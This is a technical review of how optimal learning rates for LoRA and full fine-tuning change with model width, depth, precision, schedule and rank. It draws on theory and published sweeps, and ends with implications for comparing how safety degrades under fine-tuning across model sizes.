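*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* gives another reason for caution. It finds that µP's lower learning rates for wide models mostly act as a warmup, an initial period of low rates. A pretrained checkpoint is long past that period. Later in pretraining, weight decay equalizes the updates across widths, but it has little effect in most fine-tuning runs, so width can still matter there.

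### LoRA's first steps

LoRA is closer to training from scratch, because its matrices A and B are new and their starting values are known. In the usual setup, B starts at zero and the entries of A are random, with a typical size of 1/√n. For an input x, the adapter adds this to the layer's output:

(α/r) × B(Ax)

The vector Ax has r entries, where r is the rank. If every entry of x is again 1 or −1, each entry of Ax has a typical size of 1 at any width, like the single neuron's pre-activation before training.

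On the first step, A doesn't change because its gradient passes through B, which is zero. Adam changes every entry of B by about η, with signs that make all r terms change the output in the same direction. The output therefore changes by about (α/r) × r × η = αη, whatever the width or rank. With the common choice of α = 32 and a learning rate of 1e-4, that is 0.0032.

On the second step B is no longer zero, so A starts to move as well. Each row of A has n entries, and Adam moves them all by about η in line with x. An entry of Ax therefore changes by up to η × n, just like the single neuron with an aligned update. If training repeats the same example and every step pushes in the same direction, the total change in the output after t steps is roughly

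αηt × (1 + ηn(t − 1))

| Steps | Change at width 2,048 | Change at width 8,192 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 0.012 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 26 | 3.9 |

A real run would go through these stages more slowly, because its batches contain different examples and successive steps partly cancel. A warmup would delay them further.

While the 1 in the formula's brackets dominates, the change is αηt, and models of all widths need the same learning rate. Once the other term dominates, the change is about αη²nt². Keeping the change constant across widths then requires η to fall as 1/√n, so a model four times as wide needs half the rate. With full fine-tuning, it would need a quarter. Two LoRA experiments on the same models could therefore find different effects of size if one stopped after a few steps at a low rate and the other trained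 for thousands of steps.

Evidence from Thinking Machines supports the idea that a LoRA run changes character as it goes on. They show that the early slope of the learning curve depends on the product of α, the initial size of A and the learning rate for B. How soon A moves away from its starting values depends on its initial size divided by its own learning rate. With entries of size 1/√n and a rate of 1e-4, that is about 220 steps at width 2,048 and 110 steps at width 8,192. (Ax changes sooner than this because many small changes in A add up.)

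As B grows, changes to A have more effect on the output, so the effective learning rate rises during the run. Thinking Machines found that B ended up with a larger spectral norm than A in its full runs on two datasets. In preliminary tests, the best LoRA rate was about 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in runs of under about 100 steps, and about 10 times in longer ones. These results suggest short runs need higher rates, but they don't show whether the dependence on width also changes with run length.

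### Predicted powers of width

*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) studies LoRA as the width n goes to infinity while the rank and the number of steps stay fixed. In that limit, the term containing n always dominates after the first step. With A random and B zero, the output stays bounded only if the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/√n, which matches the calculation above.

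The highest stable learning rate isn't necessarily the best one. If the learning rate η falls as 1/√n, the entries of Ax change by about η × n = √n, so they grow with width. The output stays bounded because B is small, but the large values inside the adapter can cause numerical problems. Hayou and colleagues call this internal instability. They expect the best rate to lie between 1/n, which avoids the instability, and 1/√n, which gives the most learning.

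The opposite initialization, with A zero and B random, also starts from an unchanged model. The first step moves every entry of A in line with the input, so Ax immediately changes by η × n and the highest stable learning rate falls as 1/n. The table applies these powers of n to two pairs of Llama 3 models, whose widths differ by factors of two and four.

| Method | Power of width | Fall in rate, 8B to 70B | Fall in rate, 8B to 405B |
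|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with B = 0, first step only | 0 | none | none |
| LoRA with B = 0, later steps | −0.5 to −1 | 1.4 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| LoRA with A = 0 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning of one layer | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Hayou and colleagues tested the predictions on small networks with widths from 128 to 8,192, using synthetic data and a LoRA rank of 4. At widths of about 512 and above, the best learning rate was higher with B = 0 than with A = 0. By width 8,192, the best rate with B = 0 had fallen faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n, as expected.

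Their experiments on language models are less direct, because they compare the two initializations rather than a series of widths. On RoBERTa-large, an older model with a width of 1,024, the best learning rate for one language-inference task was 8e-5 with B = 0 and 1e-5 with A = 0, and accuracy was higher with B = 0 (90.7% against 89.5%). The two initializations had the same best rate on an easier task, and also on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions. The theory gives only the power of n, and the constant in front of it depends on the task, so a predicted gap may not show up at ordinary widths.

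The same three researchers had argued in *LoRA+* (2024) that a single learning rate for A and B is a poor fit for wide models, because each entry of Ax sums over n inputs while each output of B sums over only r. They recommend a rate for A that falls as 1/n and a rate for B that doesn't depend on width. In practice, LoRA+ sets B's rate higher than A's by a large fixed ratio, and they report performance gains of 1% to 2% and up to twice the training speed.

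*Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) finds that initializing both LoRA matrices with nonzero values makes LoRA less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low. With that initialization, a shared rate below the optimum might produce a smaller false difference between model sizes, although the experiment was not about model size.

### Rank and transfer to full fine-tuning

Researchers often choose the LoRA rank without retuning the learning rate. In the framework they call Maximal-Update Adaptation, or µA, Chen and colleagues let both width and rank grow and ask which learning rate keeps the change in the adapter's output constant. They write the adapter as a × BA, so their multiplier a corresponds to α/r in the usual notation. With B = 0 at the start, the change per step is about the larger of two terms:

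ηar and η²arn

The first is the contribution of B while A is still near its random start, and the second contains the effect of A's movement. Since n is large, they set the second term to a constant and solve for η. The result depends on how the software chooses the multiplier:

| Initialization | Multiplier a | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 1 | 1/√(nr) |
| B = 0 | 1/r | 1/√n |
| A = 0 | 1 | 1/n |

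With a fixed multiplier and B initialized to zero, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate, but if the multiplier is 1/r, the best learning rate doesn't depend on rank. A study that raises the rank for its larger models while keeping the learning rate fixed could therefore make the treatment stronger or leave it about the same, depending on the software's default multiplier.

Chen and colleagues tested these rules on models including Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and an image classifier. They also used reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. As predicted, the best rate fell with rank in the first setup. In the other two, the best rates for different ranks were usually within a factor of two of each other. When B started at zero and the multiplier was 1, doubling the best rate could make training diverge for some models, particularly Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

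These experiments vary the rank within each model. The models differ in data and architecture as well as width, so the experiments support the predictions about rank much better than those about width. The derivation also covers only a single adapted layer and a single training example.

µA also predicts when a learning rate found with LoRA will work for full fine-tuning. With A = 0 and a multiplier of 1, both methods need a rate that falls as 1/n. Their best rates did coincide in most of the tests, although RoBERTa-large preferred a slightly lower rate for full fine-tuning. The shared power of n is necessary for such transfer but not sufficient, because the constants could still differ.

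The prediction for the more common setup, with B = 0, is harder to reconcile with experiments. If the best LoRA rate falls as 1/√n and the best full fine-tuning rate falls as 1/n, the ratio between them should grow as √n, doubling between widths of 2,048 and 8,192. But Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide to their training service, recommends a ratio of about ten for models of all sizes.

Goel (2025), in *LoRA Training Dynamics*, offers an explanation for a constant ratio between LoRA and full fine-tuning learning rates. In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row of n numbers. A random row barely overlaps with the direction in which the gradient is strongest, and the overlap shrinks as n grows. But each update to A strengthens the part that matches the gradient, and in a run on Llama-3.2-1B, A came close to the gradient's strongest direction within a few steps. After that, a LoRA update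 can move the weights about as far in this direction as a full update at any width, so a wide model need not have a much higher LoRA rate.

Goel then initialized A in the gradient's strongest direction. In 100-step runs on Llama-3.2-3B, the best learning rate for LoRA then matched the best rate for full fine-tuning, which suggests that the usual difference comes largely from A's random initialization. The argument uses plain gradient descent and a single strong gradient direction, and it doesn't explain why the ratio is ten. It also doesn't show how the rates themselves depend on width, since a constant ratio would only mean that both rates change by the same factor.

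### Trained blocks and numerical precision

The predictions so far leave out depth. While developing TipSweep, a method for finding a learning rate with little compute, Chen and colleagues studied how the best rate for a pretrained transformer depends on the number of blocks trained. They trained k blocks of a checkpoint, froze the others, and searched for the rate that gave the lowest final training loss.

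How fast the best learning rate fell with k depended on how the software stored the weights. Many training programs calculate with 16-bit numbers but add the updates to a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights. The best rate fell roughly as 1/k with master weights, and roughly as 1/√k when the software saved memory by updating the 16-bit weights directly.

#### The one-step loss argument

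A small training step lowers the loss by approximately the learning rate times the sum of the blocks' contributions. A block's contribution is the product of each weight's gradient and its update direction, added up over the block. If all blocks contribute a similar amount d, the loss falls by

η × k × d

The argument then assumes that the best learning rate lowers the loss by a similar amount per step however many blocks are trained, so η must fall as 1/k.

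Updating 16-bit weights directly adds a rounding problem. In bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for training, the representable numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If an Adam update would change a weight of 0.02 by 0.00001, the result rounds back to the old value. An update that small can only move weights closer to zero, where the representable numbers are denser. Raising the learning rate makes each update larger and also lets more weights move. Over the relevant range, the share of weights that move is roughly proportional to η, so the loss falls in proportion to k × η². Keeping that decrease constant requires η to scale as 1/√k.

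Chen and colleagues checked these assumptions in 20 runs on 1-billion-parameter Llama models, recording the first 3,000 steps of each. The blocks made similar contributions, and the share of weights that moved rose almost in proportion to the learning rate. The loss reduction per step at the chosen rates was also on a similar scale for every k. Another test supports the rounding explanation in particular. When the software rounded up or down at random, so that small updates were preserved on average, the best rate again fell roughly as 1/k.

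#### Range of the evidence

The main experiments trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, some on example answers and others on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on grade-school mathematics. The fitted powers of k in that experiment were −0.80 with master weights and −0.57 without them. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the best learning rate depended on how many blocks they trained but hardly on which ones.

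Precision can greatly change the learning rate that the rule gives. For a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model with 32 blocks, the rate was 7.6e-6 for training all blocks with master weights and 6.1e-5 with direct 16-bit updates. Both resulting models scored 64.0% on the programming test HumanEval. A paper that reports a learning rate without the precision therefore leaves out a possible factor of eight. If researchers used master weights for small models but direct 16-bit updates to fit a large one in memory, the same rate would probably be a weaker treatment for the large model.

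LoRA behaved differently from full fine-tuning. With B initialized to zero, a rank of 128 and adapters stored in 32 bits, the best learning rate on Llama-3.2-1B fell as about 1/√k, not 1/k. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, but they have no derivation for it.

#### From trained blocks to model size

All these experiments vary the number of trained blocks within one checkpoint, so applying the rules across model sizes is an inference. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 blocks and the 70-billion-parameter model has 80. If the rules did carry over, the extra blocks would lower the best learning rate by a factor of 2.5 for full fine-tuning with master weights, and by 1.6 for full fine-tuning without them and for LoRA. With the predicted effect of width included, the total reduction would be a factor of about 5 for full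 fine-tuning with master weights and 2.2 to 3.2 for LoRA.

The inference could fail because each block of a deep model may contribute less than each block of a shallow one. Freezing part of a checkpoint leaves the remaining blocks as pretraining made them, whereas pretraining an 80-block model spreads the computation across all 80 blocks from the start. If each block's contribution were inversely proportional to the total number of blocks, the sum would be the same in both models and depth would not affect the best learning rate.

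## Sweeps: how the best fine-tuning rate changes with model size

Theory predicts that the best learning rate scales as a power of width, but it doesn't give the constant in front and can't show whether pretrained models follow the rule. A sweep measures the best rate directly. Researchers fine-tune one model on one dataset at several learning rates, keep every other setting fixed, and find the rate with the lowest final loss. Repeating the sweep on models of different sizes shows how the best rate changes with size.

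The companies Thinking Machines and Baseten each ran a detailed sweep of learning rates across model sizes. In both sweeps, the best LoRA rate for Qwen models hardly changed with size. For Llama models, the Thinking Machines formula lowers the rate almost threefold when width quadruples, while Baseten found no change over a smaller range of widths.

### The Thinking Machines formula

Thinking Machines swept 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu3, a public collection of examples for teaching models to follow instructions. They trained each model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using a constant learning rate with no warmup. They then fitted this formula:

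best rate = base rate × M × (2000 / width)^p

M is 1 for full fine-tuning and a larger constant for LoRA. The exponent p controls how quickly the rate falls with width. If p is 0, width has no effect, and if p is 1, doubling the width halves the rate. The 2,000 is a reference width.

The researchers fitted this curve to estimated losses rather than to the 14 best rates, which are noisy. For each candidate formula, they calculated the rate it gave for each model, estimated the loss at that rate by interpolating linearly between the tested rates, and added up the losses. They chose the formula with the lowest total, which had M = 9.8 and different values of p for Llama and Qwen. They also allowed LoRA its own extra exponent, but its best value was zero, so LoRA and full fine-tuning rates fall with width in the same way.

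The constants appear in Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide for users of Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The base rate is 5e-5, M is 10, and p is 0.781 for Llama and 0.0775 for Qwen. For three widths, the formula gives these rates:

| Width | Llama 3 model with this width | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1B | 4.9e-4 | 4.9e-5 | 5.0e-4 | 5.0e-5 |
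| 4,096 | 8B | 2.9e-4 | 2.9e-5 | 4.7e-4 | 4.7e-5 |
| 8,192 | 70B | 1.7e-4 | 1.7e-5 | 4.5e-4 | 4.5e-5 |

Quadrupling the width lowers the best rate by a factor of 2.95 for Llama, which is within the range that theory predicts, but only by a factor of 1.11 for Qwen. If a researcher trains the 1-billion and 70-billion Llama models with LoRA at 4.9e-4, the small model is at its best rate and the large one is at three times its best rate. At that same rate, two Qwen models of the same widths would both be within about 10% of their best rates. According to this formula, a fixed learning rate is a serious confound for Llama but a minor one for Qwen.

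Thinking Machines don't explain why the two exponents differ by a factor of ten, and they give no uncertainty for either. The Llama 3 models up to 70 billion parameters come in only four widths, so the Llama exponent was probably fitted to very few distinct widths.

To check the formula, they measured its regret:

regret = (loss at the formula's rate − lowest loss in the sweep) / lowest loss in the sweep

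Regret was below 0.5% in fine-tuning experiments with different datasets, dataset sizes, batch sizes and LoRA ranks. For a loss of 0.69 nats, that is less than 0.0035 nats. This is a good reason to use the formula to choose a rate, but it is weaker evidence for the exponents, because a somewhat wrong rate can also have low regret.

A worked example in Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study* has the same limitation. The formula recommends 2.86e-4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In a sweep of six rates from 1e-5 to 3e-3, the lowest loss came at 3e-4, close to the recommendation. But the neighboring rates were 1e-4 and 1e-3, so 3e-4 would probably have had the lowest loss if the true optimum were anywhere between about 1.7e-4 and 5.5e-4. The Qwen exponent gives 4.7e-4 at this width, which is also consistent with the sweep.

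Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, which recommends a rate using the width formula, covers only Llama and Qwen models and returns an error for any other family. The same library has a different rule for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_full_finetune_lr_multiplier* describes a multiplier that falls as one over the square root of the parameter count. The two rules adjust for model size very differently. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama models, the full fine-tuning rule lowers the rate by a factor of 3, compared with 1.7 under the width formula. Between Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the factors are 7.3 and 1.1, respectively.

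### The Baseten sweep

O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten first published their sweep in June 2026, nine months after the Thinking Machines experiments. They used the same formula but trained on more datasets. Their nine main models were dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights. Six were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion.

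The four datasets came from Baseten customers, and each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. For LoRA, with rank 64 and α = 32, the researchers tested learning rates of 3e-5, 1e-4, 3e-4, 1e-3 and 3e-3 at four batch sizes from 8 to 64. For full fine-tuning, they tested 3e-6, 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4 at batch sizes of 16 and 64. All 1,008 runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly from its peak during training.

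The best LoRA rate was 1e-3 across all sizes in both families, and the fitted exponent was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using 1e-3 everywhere, instead of the best rate for each combination of model, dataset and batch size, raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats. O'Neill and colleagues also fitted the formula to one family and used it to predict rates for the other. The predicted rates gave losses within 0.004 nats of those from a formula fitted directly to that second family.

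For full fine-tuning, the best rate was near 3e-5, but its dependence on size was much less certain. The fitted exponent for Qwen3 was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.75. Width grows fivefold from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, so an exponent of 0.27 would lower the best rate by a factor of 1.5, and an exponent of 0.75 by a factor of 3.3. For Llama, the exponent was 0.00, with an interval from 0 to 0.97. These results are consistent with anything from no change with width to a best rate almost inversely proportional to it.

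The researchers then tried the LoRA rate on mixture-of-experts models. On a 30.5-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 1e-3 was the best of the five rates in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. They also trained models with 80 billion and 235 billion parameters at 1e-3, without a sweep. The larger model reached a lower loss on three of the four datasets. That shows the rate is usable at 235 billion parameters, but testing one rate can't show which rate is best.

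### Whether the sweeps disagree

For Qwen models, the two sweeps agree about the effect of size. With the Thinking Machines exponent for Qwen, the best rate would fall by a factor of only 1.13 over the fivefold range of widths, far too little for the Baseten sweep to detect. With the Llama exponent, it would fall by a factor of 3.5, which is more than the gap between adjacent tested rates, so the sweep would probably have shown it. The flat result is therefore evidence against a strong effect of width on the best LoRA rate in Qwen3.

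For Llama, the Baseten sweep is a much weaker test. The three models have widths from 2,048 to 4,096. With an exponent of 0.781, the best rate would fall 1.7-fold over that range, but the sweep tested rates roughly a factor of three apart. If the loss curve is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, 1e-3 would look best for any optimum between about 5.5e-4 and 1.7e-3. The optimum could be 1.2e-3 for the smallest Llama and 7e-4 for the largest, and 1e-3 would still look best for both.

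Chen and colleagues, whose own sweeps used rates only a factor of two apart, warn that when the loss is nearly flat around the optimum, training noise may determine which of two neighboring rates looks best. O'Neill and colleagues reduced the effect of such noise by scoring formulas on loss, as Thinking Machines had done, but interpolation can't recover the shape of a curve between two tested rates. Their interval for full fine-tuning of Llama also contains 0.781. A sweep that included the 70-billion-parameter Llama model would be a better test, because that model's predicted optimum is almost three times lower than the 1-billion model's.

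The best LoRA rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also differed between the two sweeps. It was 1e-3 in the Baseten sweep and 3e-4 in the Thinking Machines example, which used similarly spaced rates. Spacing alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the range of true optima that would make 1e-3 the best tested rate barely meets the range that would make 3e-4 the best.

Different schedules probably explain part of it. A cosine schedule that ends near zero has an average rate of about half its peak, so its best peak should be higher than the best constant rate. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with two datasets and three batch sizes. The table shows how much higher the loss was with a constant rate than with the cosine schedule, averaged over the six combinations. The first three rows compare the best checkpoint of each run, and the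 last row compares the final losses.

| Learning rate | Loss with constant rate minus loss with cosine schedule |
|---|---|
| 1e-4 | −0.0175 nats |
| 3e-4 | −0.0019 nats |
| 1e-3 | +0.0448 nats |
| 3e-3 | +2.03 nats |

A constant schedule helps when the rate is too low and hurts when it is high. With constant rates, 3e-4 would beat 1e-3 unless the cosine runs at 1e-3 were more than 0.047 nats better than those at 3e-4. A gap that large seems unlikely for two neighboring rates near the optimum, so the best constant rate is probably close to the 4.7e-4 that the Thinking Machines formula gives for this model.

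The best rate also depends on the data. In the Baseten sweep, the best LoRA rate was 1.3 to 1.4 times higher on the dataset with the longest examples than on the one with the shortest, and the best full fine-tuning rate was about twice as high. Every run used 5,000 examples, so runs with longer examples also trained on more tokens, and the sweep can't separate the two effects.

Batch size mattered less. Doubling it raised the best LoRA rate by about 17% in the smaller Qwen3 models and had no effect in Llama. Thinking Machines suggest scaling the rate with the square root of the batch size when batches are small, which would raise it by 41% per doubling, but say this rule doesn't always hold in fine-tuning.

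### The ratio between LoRA and full fine-tuning rates

A comparison of model sizes can mix LoRA with full fine-tuning, for instance if there isn't enough memory to fully fine-tune the large model. The best LoRA rate was about ten times the best full fine-tuning rate in the Thinking Machines sweep and about 33 times in the Baseten sweep. Using the same learning rate for both methods would therefore train the LoRA model much more weakly. If only the large model used LoRA, it could look robust for that reason alone.

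The 33 is the ratio of two tested rates, 1e-3 and 3e-5. Given the spacing between tested rates, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 100. O'Neill and colleagues caution that their data hardly constrain the multiplier, because a higher base rate with a lower multiplier fits almost as well. They recommend reusing the predicted rates instead of the ratio between them.

For a Qwen model of width 4,096, the Baseten LoRA rate is 2.1 times higher than the Thinking Machines rate (1e-3 against 4.7e-4), while the Baseten full fine-tuning rate is 1.6 times lower (3e-5 against 4.7e-5). The cosine schedule may account for the higher LoRA rate, but it makes the lower full fine-tuning rate harder to explain, because it should raise the best peak rate for both methods.

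Run length could explain another part of the gap. With 5,000 examples, a batch size of 64 gives only 78 training steps and a batch size of 16 gives 312. Thinking Machines found a ratio of about 15 in short runs, and some of the Baseten runs were short enough to expect a higher ratio. The remaining gap is about a factor of two, which the coarse spacing of the learning rates could explain.

The ratio also depends on how the software sets up LoRA, so no single conversion factor works for every LoRA experiment. When A starts at zero and the multiplier is 1, LoRA and full fine-tuning need about the same rate. On the 1-billion Llama model, Chen and colleagues found that starting B at zero instead, with a multiplier of one over the rank, raised the best LoRA rate more than tenfold. The Thinking Machines and Baseten sweeps both used α = 32 and divided it by the rank, so the LoRA setup doesn't explain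 their disagreement.

The Thinking Machines guide to LoRA now uses a ratio of ten for every model, but an earlier version recommended ratios of 20 to 100 depending on model size, with 32 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 128 for the 70-billion one. These two values equal the model's width divided by 64. A derivation in *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same values, because it predicts a ratio of width / (2α) and α was 32. The researchers rejected that derivation because the ratio stayed at ten for every model in their sweeps, and they say they have no adequate theory for this.

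The change affects comparisons between model sizes that relied on the older guide. Relative to the current guide, the LoRA rate it recommended for the same full fine-tuning rate was four times higher for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 1-billion-parameter model. A researcher who used it to adjust for size could therefore have given the larger model a stronger treatment.

### The stability ceiling

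A high shared rate could damage larger models more even if the best rate were the same at every size. In the Baseten sweep, 38 runs ended with a loss no better than the pretrained model's. All of them used LoRA at 3e-3, the highest rate tested. Each model had 16 runs at that rate, one for each combination of dataset and batch size.

| Models | Runs at 3e-3 | Runs no better than the pretrained model |
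|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 3B | 32 | 8 |
| Llama, 8B | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3, six models from 0.6B to 32B | 96 | 14 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed in every run, while the two smaller ones failed in a quarter of theirs. Another 24 runs beat the pretrained model but ended with a loss well above their lowest, so training had started to undo its earlier progress. These runs also all used a learning rate of 3e-3, and most were on Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters or on the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

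Model family seems to matter at least as much as size. Three Qwen3 models were at least as large as the biggest Llama, and together they had 48 runs at a learning rate of 3e-3. Even if all 14 Qwen3 failures were among those runs, most of the runs still beat the pretrained model. Qwen3 normalizes queries and keys, which may make it more stable, but this sweep did not test that.

The sweep shows that the ceiling tends to be lower for larger models, but not how much lower. It included no rates between 1e-3 and 3e-3, so the ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter Llama could be anywhere between those two values. The ceiling also depends on the schedule. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained at a constant 3e-3, its loss finished 1.7 to 5.0 nats above its lowest point, so the falling rate in the cosine schedule prevents much of the damage.

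O'Neill and colleagues attribute the failures to larger models having lower optimal learning rates. This conflicts with their main finding that the best LoRA rate is the same from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, unless the optimum falls by less than the gap between the rates tested. But the failures could also occur if only the highest rate a model tolerates falls with size. A model can break at 3e-3 and still learn best at 1e-3, so larger models may have less room between a good rate and a damaging one.

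A safety study needs a different correction in each case. If the optimum falls with size, a shared rate that suits the small model is too high for the large one, even in the ordinary range. If only the ceiling falls, a shared rate near 1e-3 works reasonably well for both sizes, and the bias appears at higher rates, where training may damage the large model enough that it gives strange or incoherent answers.

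### Flat loss and changing behavior

The uncertainty about the best rate has a simple mathematical cause. At a minimum, the slope of a smooth curve is zero, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the error. Near the best rate, the loss is approximately

lowest loss + c × (ln(rate / best rate))²

where c measures how curved the loss is. Suppose a threefold error raises the loss by 0.01 nats. A twofold error then raises it by 0.004 nats, and a 1.7-fold error, the difference predicted between the 1-billion and 8-billion Llama models, by only 0.0023 nats. Effects that small are easy to lose in the noise between training runs.

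Later results in Thinking Machines' *SL Hyperparameters*, a Tinker tutorial, show how little the loss can change with the learning rate. The company trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on Tulu3 with a LoRA rank of 64. Raising the rate from 4e-4 to 1e-3 lowered the test loss from 0.4776 to 0.4767, which made 1e-3 the best rate by that measure, but the training loss was lower at 4e-4. For a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the best tested rate was 4e-4. In these results, the only evidence that the larger model has a higher best rate is a difference of 0.0009 nats in test loss.

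A change in learning rate that barely affects the loss can still change safety behavior. The best learning rate minimizes loss on the fine-tuning data, so a small change from it affects the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the change. The harmful-response rate may not reach a minimum or maximum at the same point. If it is rising steadily there, it changes in direct proportion to the change in learning rate. In the invented example of harmful fine-tuning, doubling the learning rate from 1e-4 to 2e-4 raised the small model's harmful-response rate from 20% to 50%, though the same doubling could change the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat.

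O'Neill and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for eight passes through one dataset, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The losses on held-out data were nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.14 nats, but the models behaved very differently. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, the model scored 0.15 after constant-rate training and 0.39 after training with decay, down from 0.78 originally. There was only one run of each kind, and IFEval doesn't measure safety. Still, the result shows that loss on the new task can fail to reflect how training affects older abilities.

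Loss is more useful for judging performance on the trained task. Across learning rates and batch sizes for one model, lower loss usually went with better scores on the customer's evaluation, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. A researcher can use loss to find a learning rate that works well for the task, but has to measure refusals and harmful answers separately.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured both what a model learned and what it forgot. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools under two settings. With the lower learning rate and smaller batch, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its performance on older abilities. Because batch size also differed, this result can't be attributed to the learning rate alone. In wider experiments that used the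 best batch size for each learning rate, higher rates still caused more forgetting. The paper's main measure averages nine abilities, including refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), so it doesn't show how much of the loss was in safety.

*DataRx* (2026) compares learning rates for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. Higher rates generally improved task accuracy while weakening the models' safeguards. Developers who tune only for accuracy could therefore unknowingly choose a rate that does more damage to safety. Earlier studies may also have underestimated the danger of ordinary fine-tuning because they used low rates.

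*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divided Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions, into five parts by how much each was likely to weaken safety, then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each part at several learning rates. At 1e-5, the model trained on the riskiest part gave harmful answers to 13.9% of harmful requests, much less than at higher rates. The order of the five parts stayed the same at every rate. A ranking of datasets within one model can therefore stay the same even when the learning rate is poorly chosen, because every dataset gets the same treatment. But using one rate could distort a ranking of model sizes if that rate affects each size differently.

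The effect of the rate can also level off. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5e-5. On such a plateau, a twofold error in the rate would change the result little. Below it, the same error could make two equally susceptible models look very different, even if each model's rate gives almost the lowest possible loss.

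## What can be held equal when sizes are compared

Researchers often use "confound" loosely for anything that could make a comparison misleading, as when Thinking Machines say they swept the learning rate for every condition to avoid confounds from a suboptimal rate. Causal inference has a stricter definition, in which a confounder is a variable that affects the outcome, varies with the supposed cause and is not a result of that cause. For example, ice-cream sales and burglaries both rise in hot weather, so temperature confounds a test of whether one causes the other. A learning rate that is the same for every model does not vary with size, so it can't be a confounder in the strict sense.

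The problem is an interaction, because the effect of the learning rate depends on model size. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of an exposure that triples the rate of a disease in men but multiplies it by only 1.5 in women. Sex then modifies the effect of the exposure, which the guidance calls "entirely different from confounding". In a fixed-rate comparison, fine-tuning at 1e-4 corresponds to the exposure and model size to sex. The finding that the large model changed more may be accurate for that learning rate, but it can't be assumed to hold at others.

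### Interactions that come from tuning

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, found an interaction that disappeared when they tuned the learning rate. They wanted to know whether later training works better with the optimizer used in pretraining. They pretrained seven versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model with different mixtures of AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer, and then continued pretraining each one with the same seven mixtures. They split each of the 49 results into four parts:

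result = overall average + effect of first optimizer + effect of second optimizer + interaction

When every run used a learning rate of 5e-5, matching optimizers had an advantage beyond what the two separate effects predicted. That advantage vanished when each combination used its best tested rate. Every best rate was either 5e-5 or 1e-4, so learning rates that were off by about a factor of two had been enough to produce the advantage. In supervised fine-tuning, however, Zhao and colleagues saw no significant interaction in benchmark scores at either fixed or tuned rates.

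The same split applies to the invented example of two models whose harmful-response curves differ by a factor of two in learning rate. The large model gives 11 percentage points more harmful responses than the small one, averaged over rates of 1e-5, 1e-4 and 1e-3. The interaction adds about 19 points to that average gap at 1e-4 and subtracts about 10 at 1e-5 and 8 at 1e-3. The average gap itself depends on which rates the researcher includes.

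Whether an interaction exists can also depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the outcome doubles in one and rises by only a third in the other. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that if both variables affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of these scales. Model size and learning rate probably both affect harmful behavior, so merely finding an interaction between them is not informative. The size of the interaction and the scale used to measure it also matter.

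A fixed-rate experiment therefore supports a claim such as "at a learning rate of 5e-5, harmful fine-tuning changed the larger models more". The broader claim that larger models are more susceptible needs either similar results over a range of rates or a stated rule for choosing each model's rate. Giving each model its own rate can also make the effects of rate and size harder to separate. For example, the experiments in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* set rates with scaling heuristics, so rate and size could vary together.

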